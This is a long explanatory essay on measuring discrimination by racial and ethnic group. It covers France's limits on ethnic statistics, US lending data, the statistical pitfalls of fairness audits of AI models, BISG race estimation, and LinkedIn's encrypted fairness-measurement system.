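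### France's limits on ethnic statistics

France has followed a version of this principle for decades. Its constitution guarantees citizens equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion, and a 1978 law generally forbids processing data about ethnic origin. In 2007 parliament tried to make it easier to collect such data for research on diversity and discrimination, but the Constitutional Council struck the measure down. It held that studies could use facts such as a person's name, nationality or place of birth, but could not rest on race or ethnic origin.

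Many French people defend this rule as a matter of citizenship, because they think official racial groups would divide the nation. Others defend it as protection, remembering the files that the wartime Vichy government kept on Jews. The equal-treatment and privacy arguments therefore both support the rule.

The rule leaves room for some research. A large national survey, *Trajectoires et Origines*, has included questions about where people's parents were born and whether they have experienced discrimination, and since 2025 the census has included an optional question about parents' birthplace. Researchers can use the birthplace answers to identify the children of Algerian or Senegalese immigrants, but not their grandchildren or Black families from Guadeloupe, which is part of France. The data therefore miss people whom an employer or a police officer may still treat as foreign.

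Researchers can also ask people how others see them. In a 2016 survey by the Défenseur des droits, France's official rights watchdog, 80% of young men who said others took them for Arab or Black had been through a police identity check in the previous five years, compared with 16% of everyone else. Another method is to send employers matched applications from invented applicants. Researchers working with the French labour ministry did this between 2019 and 2021 and found that applications with North African names were about 32% less likely to get a reply.

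So discrimination persists under France's rule, and researchers can still detect it, but they have to rely on special surveys and experiments. Fictional CVs can show that employers as a whole prefer one kind of name, but a French bank that wants to know whether its own model turns away too many of its Black customers usually has no racial labels to check it with. In principle, the EU's new Article 4a exception could allow such a bank to collect labels for a test, but it is unclear how that would fit with the Constitutional Council's 2007 ruling.

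### What American lending data have revealed

In the United States, mortgage lenders must ask for an applicant's race, but most other lenders are not allowed to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) kept this division in its 2026 changes to its rules on credit discrimination. In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to report similar data on small business loans, but the CFPB did not issue a rule until 2023, and in November 2025 it proposed narrowing the rule and delaying it until 2028.

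Larger mortgage lenders have had to report applicants' race since 1990, and the first figures caused an outcry. In Boston, lenders had rejected about 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. Bankers objected, correctly, that the reports left out credit histories and debts. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Munnell, Tootell and colleagues collected the missing details for about 3,000 applications. Among applicants with similar finances, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to about eight.

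Both sides can use this result. Factors other than the applicant's race explained more than half of the original gap, as people who distrust raw disparities would expect. But a substantial gap remained, and nobody would have looked for the missing details without the first figures. Other economists then argued for years about whether errors in the data explained the rest.

Researchers have also used mortgage records to study automated lending. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared interest rates on mortgages that carried the same risk for the lender because a government-backed body had guaranteed them. Black and Hispanic borrowers still paid higher rates, which cost them an estimated total of over $450 million a year. For one large class of loans, the gaps at online lenders that relied on algorithms were similar to those at traditional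 lenders.

The evidence is thinner for other kinds of credit. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rules, considered letting lenders ask about race for all loans but decided against it in 2003, partly because it feared that some would use the answers to discriminate. Economists have had to work around the ban. In *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, Butler, Mayer and Weston (2023) identified car buyers' race by linking their credit files to mortgage records. They estimated that lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants 1.5 percentage points less often than comparable white applicants, and charged those they approved interest rates about 0.7 percentage points higher. The study still depended on the rule that requires mortgage lenders to ask about race, and it could cover only people who had applied for a mortgage.

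The mortgage records also provide a test of the prediction that reporting leads to quotas. If lenders had felt strong pressure to equalise their figures, the gap in rejections should have closed. In 2022, after three decades of public reporting, they still turned down about 16% of Black applicants for ordinary home-purchase loans and 7% of white ones. Some lenders may have bent their standards for particular applicants, but these totals would not show it.

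### Whether group statistics feed prejudice

Another worry is that publishing a gap makes people think worse of the group that fares worse. In *Racial Disparities in Incarceration Increase Acceptance of Punitive Policies*, Hetey and Eberhardt (2014) showed 62 white voters at a railway station near San Francisco a video of prisoners' photographs, in which either 25% or 45% of the prisoners were Black. They then offered everyone a real petition to soften California's "three strikes" law, which imposed very long sentences on repeat offenders. Just over half of those who saw fewer Black prisoners signed it, compared with 27% of those who saw more.

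In a second study, 164 white New Yorkers read that either 40% or 60% of prisoners were Black. Of those who saw the lower figure, 33% were willing to sign a petition against the city's "stop and frisk" searches, compared with 12% of those who saw the higher one. The higher figure also made people more worried about crime, which seemed to explain their reluctance to sign.

These differences are large, but the samples are small. In the first study, the whole effect comes to about eight signatures. In a well-known 2007 study with a similar finding, Peffley and Hurwitz reported that white Americans' support for the death penalty rose from 65% to 77% when they heard the argument that it was unfair because most of the people executed were Black. Butler, Nyhan and colleagues repeated that experiment in *Revisiting White Backlash* (2018) and found no such rise. Their test concerned executions rather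 than prison numbers, so it does not refute Hetey and Eberhardt's results, but it is a reason not to base policy on those results alone.

Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues (2022) used larger samples in *Highlighting COVID-19 Racial Disparities Can Reduce Support for Safety Precautions Among White U.S. Residents*. In the autumn of 2020 they surveyed 498 white Americans and found that those who thought the racial gap in COVID-19 was bigger were less afraid of the disease. Because this correlation could have had many causes, they ran an experiment with another 1,505 white Americans. People who read about the gap and the long-standing inequalities behind it became less fearful, felt less empathy for those at risk and gave less support to safety measures.

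Explaining the social causes of the disparity did not prevent this reaction, which counts against the advice to publish every disparity with such an explanation. The reaction was not universal, however. In a similar experiment, Harell and Lieberman (2021) found that white people with warm feelings towards Black people became more supportive of public health measures when they learned of the gap, while those with colder feelings became less supportive.

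The design of a chart can also affect how people explain differences between groups. In *Dispersion vs Disparity*, Holder and Xiong (2022) ran four experiments with people recruited online. Some saw bar charts or single dots, which give only each group's average. Others saw charts that also showed how much individuals varied within each group and how far the groups overlapped, for example by plotting a dot for every person. People who saw only averages agreed more with the idea that a group's own qualities had caused its worse results. A bar chart makes it easy to imagine that everyone in the lower group does badly.

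The participants in these studies were members of the public, not engineers testing software. Most of them looked at facts about prisoners or patients, and in two of the studies they might have felt that the problem affected only other people. An internal test of a face recognition product measures how often the software fails, so the software is the obvious thing to blame. These experiments give a company little reason to avoid such a test, but they do give it a reason to show the spread within each group when it presents the results.

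A lender's table of missed payments by race is closer to the prison statistics, because it describes the borrowers and not the model. Staff who see it may conclude that one group is a bad risk and let that belief affect decisions they make without software, such as whom to call back or how patiently to deal with a late payment. The lender can reduce this danger by showing the table only to its compliance team.

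## Whether comparisons between groups can be trusted

Supporters and critics of collecting group labels both rely on measured disparities, such as the gap in Boston mortgage rejections. These figures can be wrong or misleading even if every group label is accurate.

### Small groups and margins of error

Suppose a speech recognition product fails for 10% of its users. A test on 100 users will usually measure a failure rate between 4% and 16%, because the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With 10,000 users, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points. The gap between two groups' failure rates is less certain than either rate, so with 100 people in each group, the margin on the gap is about 8 points. Even if the product served both groups equally well, about a quarter of such tests would show a gap of 5 points or more.

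An error rate is often based on fewer people than the size of the group suggests, because a false negative rate counts only people who had the outcome. In one comparison, *Same Model, Different People* (2026) measured how well a model caught hospital readmissions in different racial groups, with only 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in another.

Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 96 cells. A sample of 10,000 people would average about 104 per cell, but some cells would have far fewer. If an ethnic group is 1% of the sample, a tenth of its members are over 75 and 15% of those are disabled, the sample will contain only one or two disabled people over 75 from that group, counting both sexes. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance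 across intersectional subgroups*, drew a sample of 5,000 American diabetes patients that included 620 women aged 80 or over, only six of whom were Hispanic. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which again hides their members in an average.

Some groups are too small for any result to show a disparity. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be. If a programme turns down 90% of all applicants, there is about a 12% chance that it will turn down every member of a group of 20, even if it treats them like everyone else. Even when every member is turned down, the result is significant at the usual 5% level only if the group has at least 35 members. If the programme turns down half of all applicants, a group of ten is large enough, but only if at least nine of them are turned down.

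Many audits apply one cut-off, such as a gap of 5 points, to groups of every size. *Same Model, Different People* repeated audits while changing only how the computer carried out the arithmetic. The pass-or-fail verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval (the range of gaps reasonably consistent with the data) included the cut-off, and in none of the other 43. The cases shared data, so they are not independent, but they suggest that auditors should report the interval as well as the verdict. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds Ferrara and colleagues' intervals into the measure of unfairness itself.

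Tests of language models have the same problem, except that the sample consists of questions instead of people. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) shortened a social bias test of 1,998 questions about pictures, trying five selections of questions at each length. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL, typically varied between selections by 0.8 points with half the questions and by 2.9 points with about an eighth of them.

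### Many comparisons, some false alarms

At the 5% significance level, one comparison in 20 will look significant on average, even if the system treats everyone identically. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With 96 comparisons, at least one false alarm is almost certain, and the auditor should expect about five.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold for each is 0.25%, so a gap has to be about 1.5 times as large to count as statistically significant. This makes false accusations against developers less likely, but it also makes real failures in small groups harder to find.

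Making fewer comparisons reduces the risk of mistaking a random gap for a real one. Comparing each of 96 groups with every other would take 4,560 tests. *meval*, a set of statistical tools for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), instead compares each group once, with people who differ from it in every listed respect. For example, it would compare women under 25 with people aged 25 or over who are not women. This takes only one test per group, but it cannot show whether sex or age matters more. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, because the largest of many random gaps can easily look like a real difference.

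*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) unintentionally shows how easily gaps between groups appear. Alsayed tested face recognition on photographs that had no demographic labels, so he grouped people by the first letter of their names. He still reported gaps in accuracy between these groups, and did not test whether chance could explain them.

### Borrowing information from other groups

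Statistical models can improve the estimate for a small group by using results from similar groups. Suppose a system makes errors for 20% of people overall, and the true error rates for most groups are within about 5 points of that. It makes errors for two of the six people in one group and 200 of the 600 in another. The measured rate is 33% in both, but a standard model of this kind would estimate about 21% for the group of six and 32% for the group of 600, because a high rate among only six people is more likely to be due to chance.

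This works well if groups resemble one another. But if the system really fails a third of people like those six, the model hides the problem the audit was meant to find.

Herlihy and colleagues' version first estimates how results vary with race, age and sex separately, and with medical facts such as earlier hospital visits. It then adjusts the estimate for a particular combination, such as older Hispanic women, only if the data support the change. To test it, they drew repeated samples from about 74,000 hospital admissions, for which they could calculate the true rates. For groups of 25 or fewer, their estimates were much more accurate than simple counts.

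The confidence intervals improved less, narrowing by 20% at most. An earlier method, from *Model-based metrics* (2021), produced narrower intervals, but in Herlihy and colleagues' tests these missed the true value too often. Even with their own method, Herlihy and colleagues found no significant differences in false negative rates between groups. They concluded that the sample was too small to show whether the model worked equally well for every group.

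### When the groups' risks differ

A larger sample reduces the role of chance but does not explain why a gap exists. In an invented example, a hospital model gives each patient a 10%, 30% or 70% risk of returning within a month, and nurses visit those who score 70%. Each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 300 return:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 10% | 200, of whom 20 returned | 500, of whom 50 returned |
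| Scored 30% | 700, of whom 210 returned | 250, of whom 75 returned |
| Scored 70% and flagged | 100, of whom 70 returned | 250, of whom 175 returned |
| **False negative rate** | 77% | 42% |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, the threshold is the same for everyone, and both groups return equally often. The model may predict as well as possible, but it still misses far more of the returning patients in group A, because most people in A have a moderate risk that falls below the threshold.

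The same table could also come from a hospital that serves A badly. Suppose the 700 patients who scored 30% are really 140 people with a 70% risk and 560 with a 20% risk, and the model cannot distinguish them because the hospital keeps poorer records on A. Their average risk is still 30%, so the score is calibrated. With better records, the model would flag the 140, and A's false negative rate would fall to 44%, almost the same as B's. An auditor has to examine the records to find out which explanation is true, because the gap and the calibration are the same under both.

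Sutariya and Petersen found a real case in which the threshold mattered. Their model looked for disease in chest X-rays, and the share of ill patients it wrongly classified as healthy differed significantly between racial groups. But they found no significant difference in how well it ranked healthy patients above ill ones within each group. Using a single threshold for every group produced a different mix of errors in each. The ill patients classified as healthy were still at risk, but a developer who knew the threshold was the cause would look at it before collecting more X-rays.

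### What equal performance should look like

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this argument. The researchers, mostly at Google, considered a model that makes the best possible use of the information it receives and has unlimited data from the right population. They also assumed that predicting accurately for every group serves fairness. They showed that even this model's performance will usually differ between groups, in ways that depend on what causes the outcome and how the groups differ.

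They distinguished four simple cases. The examples here are invented, and the last two columns show what the best group-blind model guarantees:

| How the groups differ | Example | Same score means same risk | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the facts the model sees (covariate shift) | One group is older, but age raises the risk equally in both | Yes | No |
| In what those facts imply (outcome shift) | The same blood pressure is more dangerous in one group | No | No |
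| In how common the illness is (label shift) | A disease is more common in one group but looks the same on a scan | No | Yes |
| In how the illness looks (presentation shift) | A rash is equally common in both groups but harder to see on dark skin | No | No |

An auditor can therefore expect equal error rates only under label shift. When the best model is given the group label, the same score means the same risk in every group in all four cases, but equal error rates are no longer guaranteed in any of them.

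Pfohl and colleagues recommend that auditors supplement group comparisons with one that adjusts for a known difference between the groups. Suppose a model gets 5% of simple cases and 25% of complex cases wrong, and 20% of all patients are complex cases. Its overall error rate is 9%. In group B, where 60% of patients are complex cases, the error rate is 17%. If the auditor reweights the whole population so that complex cases make up 60% of it too, the overall error rate also becomes 17%, so the mix of cases explains the whole gap. If B's actual error rate were 22%, 5 points of the gap would remain unexplained.

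An auditor can compare people from different groups who have the same model score, to test whether that score means the same risk in each group. If the model is group-blind, the auditor can also compare people with the same input facts, to test whether group membership carries information about the outcome that those facts miss. A related check is to build the model with and without group labels and see whether the labels improve its predictions.

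The researchers tried these checks on Californian census data. When they predicted who had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, and the other facts did not generally explain the gaps in performance. When they predicted who earned over $50,000, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and the other facts explained more of the gaps. An auditor who saw only the gaps would not have known that the explanations differed.

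A bad model can also pass these checks. If the model in the example is wrong about 25% of complex cases only because its developer trained it on too few of them, the reweighted comparison will still account for the whole gap, even though the developer's neglect harms Group B most. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection about university departments also applies here, since a fact held constant may itself be part of the unfairness.

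### People missing from the data

An audit can also fail because its data leaves out relevant people. A lender knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A hospital has no record of people who fell ill but never came in.

Selection bias does less damage if the model's inputs include the facts that determined who got into the data. Pfohl and colleagues showed that if selection depends only on those inputs or on people's group, the best model that uses group labels still works for the whole population. If selection depends only on the outcome, the model's scores will be equally wrong for every group. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, the scores may not be comparable across groups.

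One of their simulations used this last kind of selection. People without the outcome had an 80% chance of entering the data, whichever group they belonged to. People with the outcome had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other. If the outcome were an illness and each group had 1,000 people, 400 of them ill, the data would include 200 ill and 480 healthy people from the first group, and 100 ill and 480 healthy people from the second. The rate of illness would appear to be 29% in the first group and 17% in the second, although the true rate is 40% in both.

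A model that learned those rates would underestimate risk for everyone, and most of all for the second group. An audit using the same records would find the model perfectly calibrated for both groups. Collecting ten times as many records in the same way would make the auditor more confident without revealing the error. Finding it requires knowing how people came to be in the data or getting information from outside it, for instance by surveying people who never visited the hospital.

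### Measures that disagree

Even with good data, the choice of measure can decide which model looks fairest. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked open-source models that handle both text and images whether two photographs showed the same person. They compared how often each model wrongly matched different people in four ethnic groups, using several measures. One was the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, and another was the ratio between them. A third divided the highest rate by an average of all four. The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, measures inequality across all the groups. On all of these, lower is fairer:

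| Model | Overall error rate | Gap | Ratio | Highest against average | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | **2.0 points** | 1.53 | 1.33 | 0.092 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 2.38 | 1.45 | 0.167 |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 3.3 points | 1.40 | **1.12** | 0.064 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 10.3 points | **1.35** | 1.14 | **0.059** |

Bold marks the best result among all eight models that gave usable scores. FaceLLM-8B is fairest by the gap, Idefics3-8B by the comparison with the average, and Qwen2-VL-2B by the other two measures, although Qwen2-VL-2B is wrong about a third of the time. A model that makes many mistakes in every group can still have a low ratio between groups. On a second set of photographs, the model with the lowest Gini coefficient, Ovis1.5, was barely better than chance.

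The group with the highest error rate also depended on the photographs used. On the first set, it was White people for five of the eight models, but on the second it was African people for all eight. These models are much less accurate than dedicated face recognition software, so the results do not show which groups that software is least accurate for. But they show that a company could choose the measure and test set that suited it and still advertise the results truthfully.

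Test designers can also hide a gap between groups by their choice of match threshold. Some studies give each group the threshold that maximises its own accuracy, which *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) calls overly optimistic about fairness. The international standard for such tests recommends one threshold for everybody, and passport gates normally use the same threshold whatever the traveller's ethnicity.

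### Finding groups nobody named

All these comparisons require someone to choose the groups in advance, but the worst failures may affect people in groups that no form records. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used software to find the groups. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. A second model, trained on ordinary pictures, converted each X-ray into a list of numbers, and the software sorted X-rays with similar lists and similar predictions into 15 groups. The researchers then measured the gaps on a separate set of 22,281 images, using a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons.

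The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as sex, race and other illnesses. The discovered groups reflected how the hospital took the X-ray, or devices in the picture, more than demographics. In one group, which contained many men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts. A hospital that knew this could send similar patients' X-rays to a specialist.

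Part of the wider range comes from the method. The software formed the groups using the model's own predictions, so it clustered many X-rays that the model had called positive. In the worst group, the model caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the normal ones, as one would expect when most predictions in the group are positive. With the information they had, the researchers also could not determine what the patients in several of the groups had in common.

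Other search tools can miss real gaps. *FairTree* (2026) tested the tool SliceLine on simulated data in 24 conditions, 20 of which contained a real gap between two groups. At its default setting, SliceLine found none of these gaps. Automatic discovery is useful because it can work without group labels, but it cannot replace them. A hospital cannot learn from a group of similar X-rays whether its model fails Black patients more often, which discrimination law may require it to know.

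### When better measurement is not enough

Supporters of collecting group data can reply that these faults are reasons to improve measurement rather than abandon it. If a company stops measuring a gap, the gap remains, but the company no longer knows how large it is. Many of the faults have known remedies. The National Physical Laboratory used equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces in its police database, so no group was too small to study. An auditor can choose the groups and measures before seeing the results, publish the margins of error, and check whether the mix of cases explains a gap.

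The reply is weaker when a test gives no sign that it has failed. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a clean audit may mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor examined the wrong facts, or that the group was too small. They built artificial patient data with known faults and tested a tool for identifying the cause of a gap. It was right in all 144 cases that met its assumptions. When they had it examine the wrong facts, it missed the cause in all 48 cases where the model was at fault, and gave no warning.

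More data of the same kind will not help if the test measures the wrong outcome, such as cost instead of illness. It also cannot settle whether missing an ill patient is worse than alarming a healthy one. Some groups will stay too small to compare reliably. A hospital could pool its records with others to find more Hispanic women over 80, but it would then be sharing sensitive data about people who are easy to identify. If it has only six such patients of its own, it would probably learn more by asking a doctor to read their files.

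## Measuring disparities without asking people for their group

A lender with two million customers and no record of their race cannot check whether it treats racial groups equally by reading individual files. It could instead estimate each customer's race from information it already holds, calculate the results by group and keep only the totals. If this worked, supporters of collection could compare groups without the register of individual labels that privacy critics fear. But the estimates must be accurate enough to measure a gap, and the lender must use them without creating such a register.

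### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the late 2000s for insurers that did not know their members' race. It combines two sets of census tables. One gives the share of people with each common surname who belong to each racial or ethnic group, and the other shows where each group lives. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains that the analyst divides the number of a group's members in an area by the group's total number. The analyst then multiplies this figure by the surname share for each group and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

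Here is an invented example with only two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of belonging to the group, given the surname | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that a member of the group lives in this area | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| The two multiplied | 0.0012 | 0.0002 |
| **Rescaled (divided by 0.0014)** | **86%** | **14%** |

Members of A are four times as likely as members of B to live in this area, so the address raises the odds that the person belongs to A from 3:2 to 6:1. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), someone named Diaz in ZIP code 90403, in Santa Monica, California, has an 81% chance of being Hispanic, a 13% chance of being white and a 4% chance of being Asian or a Pacific Islander.

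Analysts use BISG when their records contain names and addresses but not race. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a case study of Los Angeles, relies on it because California does not collect voters' race when they register.

### Where the estimates go wrong

BISG assumes that surname and location are independent within each group, so once you know a person's race, knowing their address doesn't help predict their surname. This is often false. Lee is a common surname among Korean, Chinese, white and Black Americans, but not among Indian Americans. In a neighbourhood where most Asian residents are Indian, BISG would raise its estimate of the chance that a Mr Lee is Asian because many Asian people live there, even though few of them share his name and he may well be white or Black.

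*An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reduces this problem by adding voter lists, which show how common each surname is in each place. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files leave out many of their rarer names, which also causes errors. Marriage causes more, because a woman who takes her husband's surname is assigned the racial probabilities for that name. Surnames distinguish poorly between Black and white Americans, so estimates for these groups depend heavily on address.

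Both inputs come from the census held every ten years, so the proposal to drop race from the 2030 census would leave BISG with ageing tables. The method could still be used for a while, as LinkedIn's system, described below, still used 2010 tables when the company published its account in 2026. But old tables bias the results. Suppose a neighbourhood was 80% Black in 2010 and richer white residents have since moved in. BISG would treat many of the newcomers as probably Black, and their high loan approval rates would make Black applicants appear to do better than they do. The Census Bureau's sample surveys could update the figures for larger areas, but not the surname list, because a sample contains few people with any one uncommon name.

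### Turning probabilities into a gap

In 2013 the CFPB used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over what minority borrowers paid for car loans. The case cost Ally $98 million. Republicans in Congress called the method "junk science". Studies of mortgages, where lenders do record race, found that estimated labels tended to exaggerate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how this bias arises.

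An analyst can turn a figure such as 86% into a fixed label by placing everyone above a cut-off in the group and dropping people who do not reach the cut-off for any group. Chen and colleagues give the example of a lender with 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from A and 30 from B, and the lender approves them all. The poor neighbourhood has 30 from A and 70 from B, and the lender rejects them all. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who knows only the neighbourhoods and uses a 50% cut-off labels everyone in the rich one A and everyone in the poor one B. The measured approval rates are then 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 points.

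The mistakes distort the measured disparity so much because they depend on the outcome. The analyst mislabels the 30 members of B who got loans and the 30 members of A who did not.

The other option is to weight each person by the probabilities. Each applicant in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. In this example, weighting gives exactly the right answer because the lender treats everyone in a neighbourhood the same way. It gives a wrong answer when neighbours from different groups get different results. The table shows the same 200 applicants under three lender policies. The first and last policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the middle one is invented.

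| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap with fixed labels | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all of the rich area and none of the poor area | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich area: approves 80% of A, 60% of B. Poor area: 40% of A, 20% of B | 36 points | 48 points | 19 points |
| Rich area: approves 70% of A, 80% of B. Poor area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

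Under the middle policy, the lender favours A over B in both neighbourhoods, and weighting understates the gap by almost half. This is a serious weakness, because a test for discrimination should detect unequal treatment of neighbours.

Chen and colleagues then tried both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicants' stated race. The public data had no surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract (a small area) alone. Fixed labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Most applicants lived in places where lenders approved white people more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in the middle row of the table.

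The size of the error with fixed labels depended on the cut-off for assigning them, which is arbitrary. When the researchers raised it from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants without any label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement of the disparity grew. A stricter cut-off makes each label more reliable, but the people who still have one are less typical of their group. In this case, the applicants still labelled Black lived in overwhelmingly Black areas, where Black applicants were approved less often than elsewhere.

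The true gap does not always lie between the two methods' estimates. It did for these mortgages, but in the last row of the table both methods overstate the gap. To tell which case applies, an analyst has to know, or assume, how lenders treat neighbours of different races.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a surname does not affect the outcome once race, place and other known facts are the same. Suppose that, in one neighbourhood, 90% of people with one surname are Black and lenders approve 50% of them. Of people with another surname, 10% are Black and lenders approve 74%. If everyone else is white, the only approval rates that fit are 47% for Black applicants and 77% for white applicants, a gap of 30 points. With equal numbers of each surname, weighting would give a gap of only 19 points.

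The new assumption is reasonable for a lender whose software ignores names. It is much less reasonable for an employer who reads them, because an applicant with a distinctively Hispanic surname may fare worse than a Hispanic applicant whose surname is Martin.

### When the data support only a range

Without such an assumption, even unlimited data may not reveal the size of a gap. Suppose a lender approved 70 loans in a neighbourhood with 60 white and 40 Black applicants, but nobody recorded who got them. If all 60 white applicants and 10 Black applicants were approved, the approval rates would be 100% for white applicants and 25% for Black applicants. If all 40 Black applicants and 30 white applicants were approved, the rates would be 50% for white applicants and 100% for Black applicants. The gap could therefore be anything from 75 points in favour of white applicants to 50 points in favour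 of Black applicants. Data on ten thousand more applicants in the same proportions would not narrow this range.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that this problem is general. Unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the outcome, a range of gap sizes will fit the data equally well. They argue that analysts should report the whole range, and they provide ways to calculate it.

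They tried this on nearly 15,000 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both to estimate race. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were all wide and included zero. BISG should do better because it adds surnames and uses smaller areas, but the researchers could not test it with the public data.

The researchers got a clearer answer in their other case, a formula for choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin, because they had better proxies. Certain genes predict both a patient's race and the dose they need. Using those genes, the researchers could conclude without knowing anyone's race that the formula missed Asian patients who needed a high dose more often than it missed other patients who needed one. They could not determine the direction of the gap between Black and white patients.

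A range can still be enough to act on. In 2023 Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, some of them at the US Treasury, estimated how often the IRS audits taxpayers of different races. They estimated race from names and addresses, and combined a method likely to understate the gap with one likely to overstate it. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers between 2.9 and 4.7 times as often as everyone else. Even the low end of that range is large enough that the agency should look for the cause.

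### How LinkedIn combines two secret files

Even a good estimate creates a privacy problem, because a table of customers' probable races is almost as dangerous as a table of their actual races. LinkedIn tests its own AI with a system meant to keep the company from ever having such a table in usable form alongside its members' results. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system.

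About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race in its voluntary survey. The company first tried to correct statistically for differences between these members and the rest. The corrected estimates got the direction of bias right but not its size. The company also rejected a plan to store scrambled survey answers, because it did not want any lasting link between members and racial labels.

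The system it built divides the work between two teams. The testing team has the racial data, and the product team has the results of the AI being tested, such as how well it ranked each member. Neither team should see a member's identity, race and result together.

The testing team starts by randomly changing some of the survey answers. It uses BISG for members who did not answer, then combines the two sources into a list of six probabilities for each member. It also lowers the highest probabilities by a small random amount, because a figure close to 100% would suggest that the member had answered the survey.

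The two teams then have to match their records without showing each other who is in them. Each team encrypts its member IDs with its own secret key, then uses that key to encrypt the other team's encrypted IDs. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so the doubly encrypted IDs match when they belong to the same member. The product team also shuffles the testing team's records before returning them, so that their order reveals nothing. After matching the records, the testing team deletes the IDs.

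The testing team then decrypts the racial probabilities, which no longer have names or IDs attached. The results stay encrypted in a form that lets the team add them and multiply them by ordinary numbers without reading them. Suppose the results for three members are 1, 0 and 1, and their probabilities of being Black are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The weighted total is 1.0 and the probabilities sum to 1.5, so the average result for Black members is about 0.67. The testing team calculates both totals in encrypted form and multiplies each by the same secret random number. The product team can then decrypt them and divide one by the other, which gives the correct average without revealing the original totals.

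The matching and encryption protect members during a test, and randomly changing some survey answers protects them if somebody compares the results of many tests. Survey researchers have used this technique, called randomised response, since the 1960s to ask embarrassing questions. It also provides differential privacy, whose strength depends on a setting called ε. With six racial categories, the computer keeps a true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5), and each of the five wrong answers is equally likely. If e^ε is 5, it keeps the true answer half the time and changes it to each of the others 10% of the time. Anyone who sees the answer "Black" then knows that a Black member was only five times as likely as any other member to produce it.

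LinkedIn's own setting is much weaker. Its ε is 4.5, which makes e^ε about 90, so the computer leaves about 95% of true answers unchanged. Osoba and colleagues accept that this would not be a strong guarantee on its own, so they combine it with the encryption, the deletion of records and rules such as a minimum size for the population tested.

Both teams work for LinkedIn, which could change the rules or combine the files. The design gives members strong protection against a curious employee or a thief who breaks in after the test. Their main protection against LinkedIn's management, or a government that can give the company orders, is that no old file remains to hand over.

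### What LinkedIn found

Osoba and colleagues tested the encrypted arithmetic on artificial data with known correct answers. Across 40,000 simulated searches, the system reproduced those answers to within 0.0003. This shows that encryption does not distort the calculation, but not that the racial estimates are accurate.

The BISG estimates were checked against members' survey answers. Adding first names made almost no difference. Leaving out location slightly improved the average fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. The survey is an imperfect standard, because the members who answered it differ systematically from those who did not.

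That difference also appeared when the researchers estimated the share of members in senior jobs. Using their system, they estimated 23.3% for white members and 21.9% for Black members, while an earlier analysis of survey respondents alone found 34.6% and 33.4%. The racial gaps are similar, but a company that relied on the respondents would have greatly overestimated the share of its members in senior jobs.

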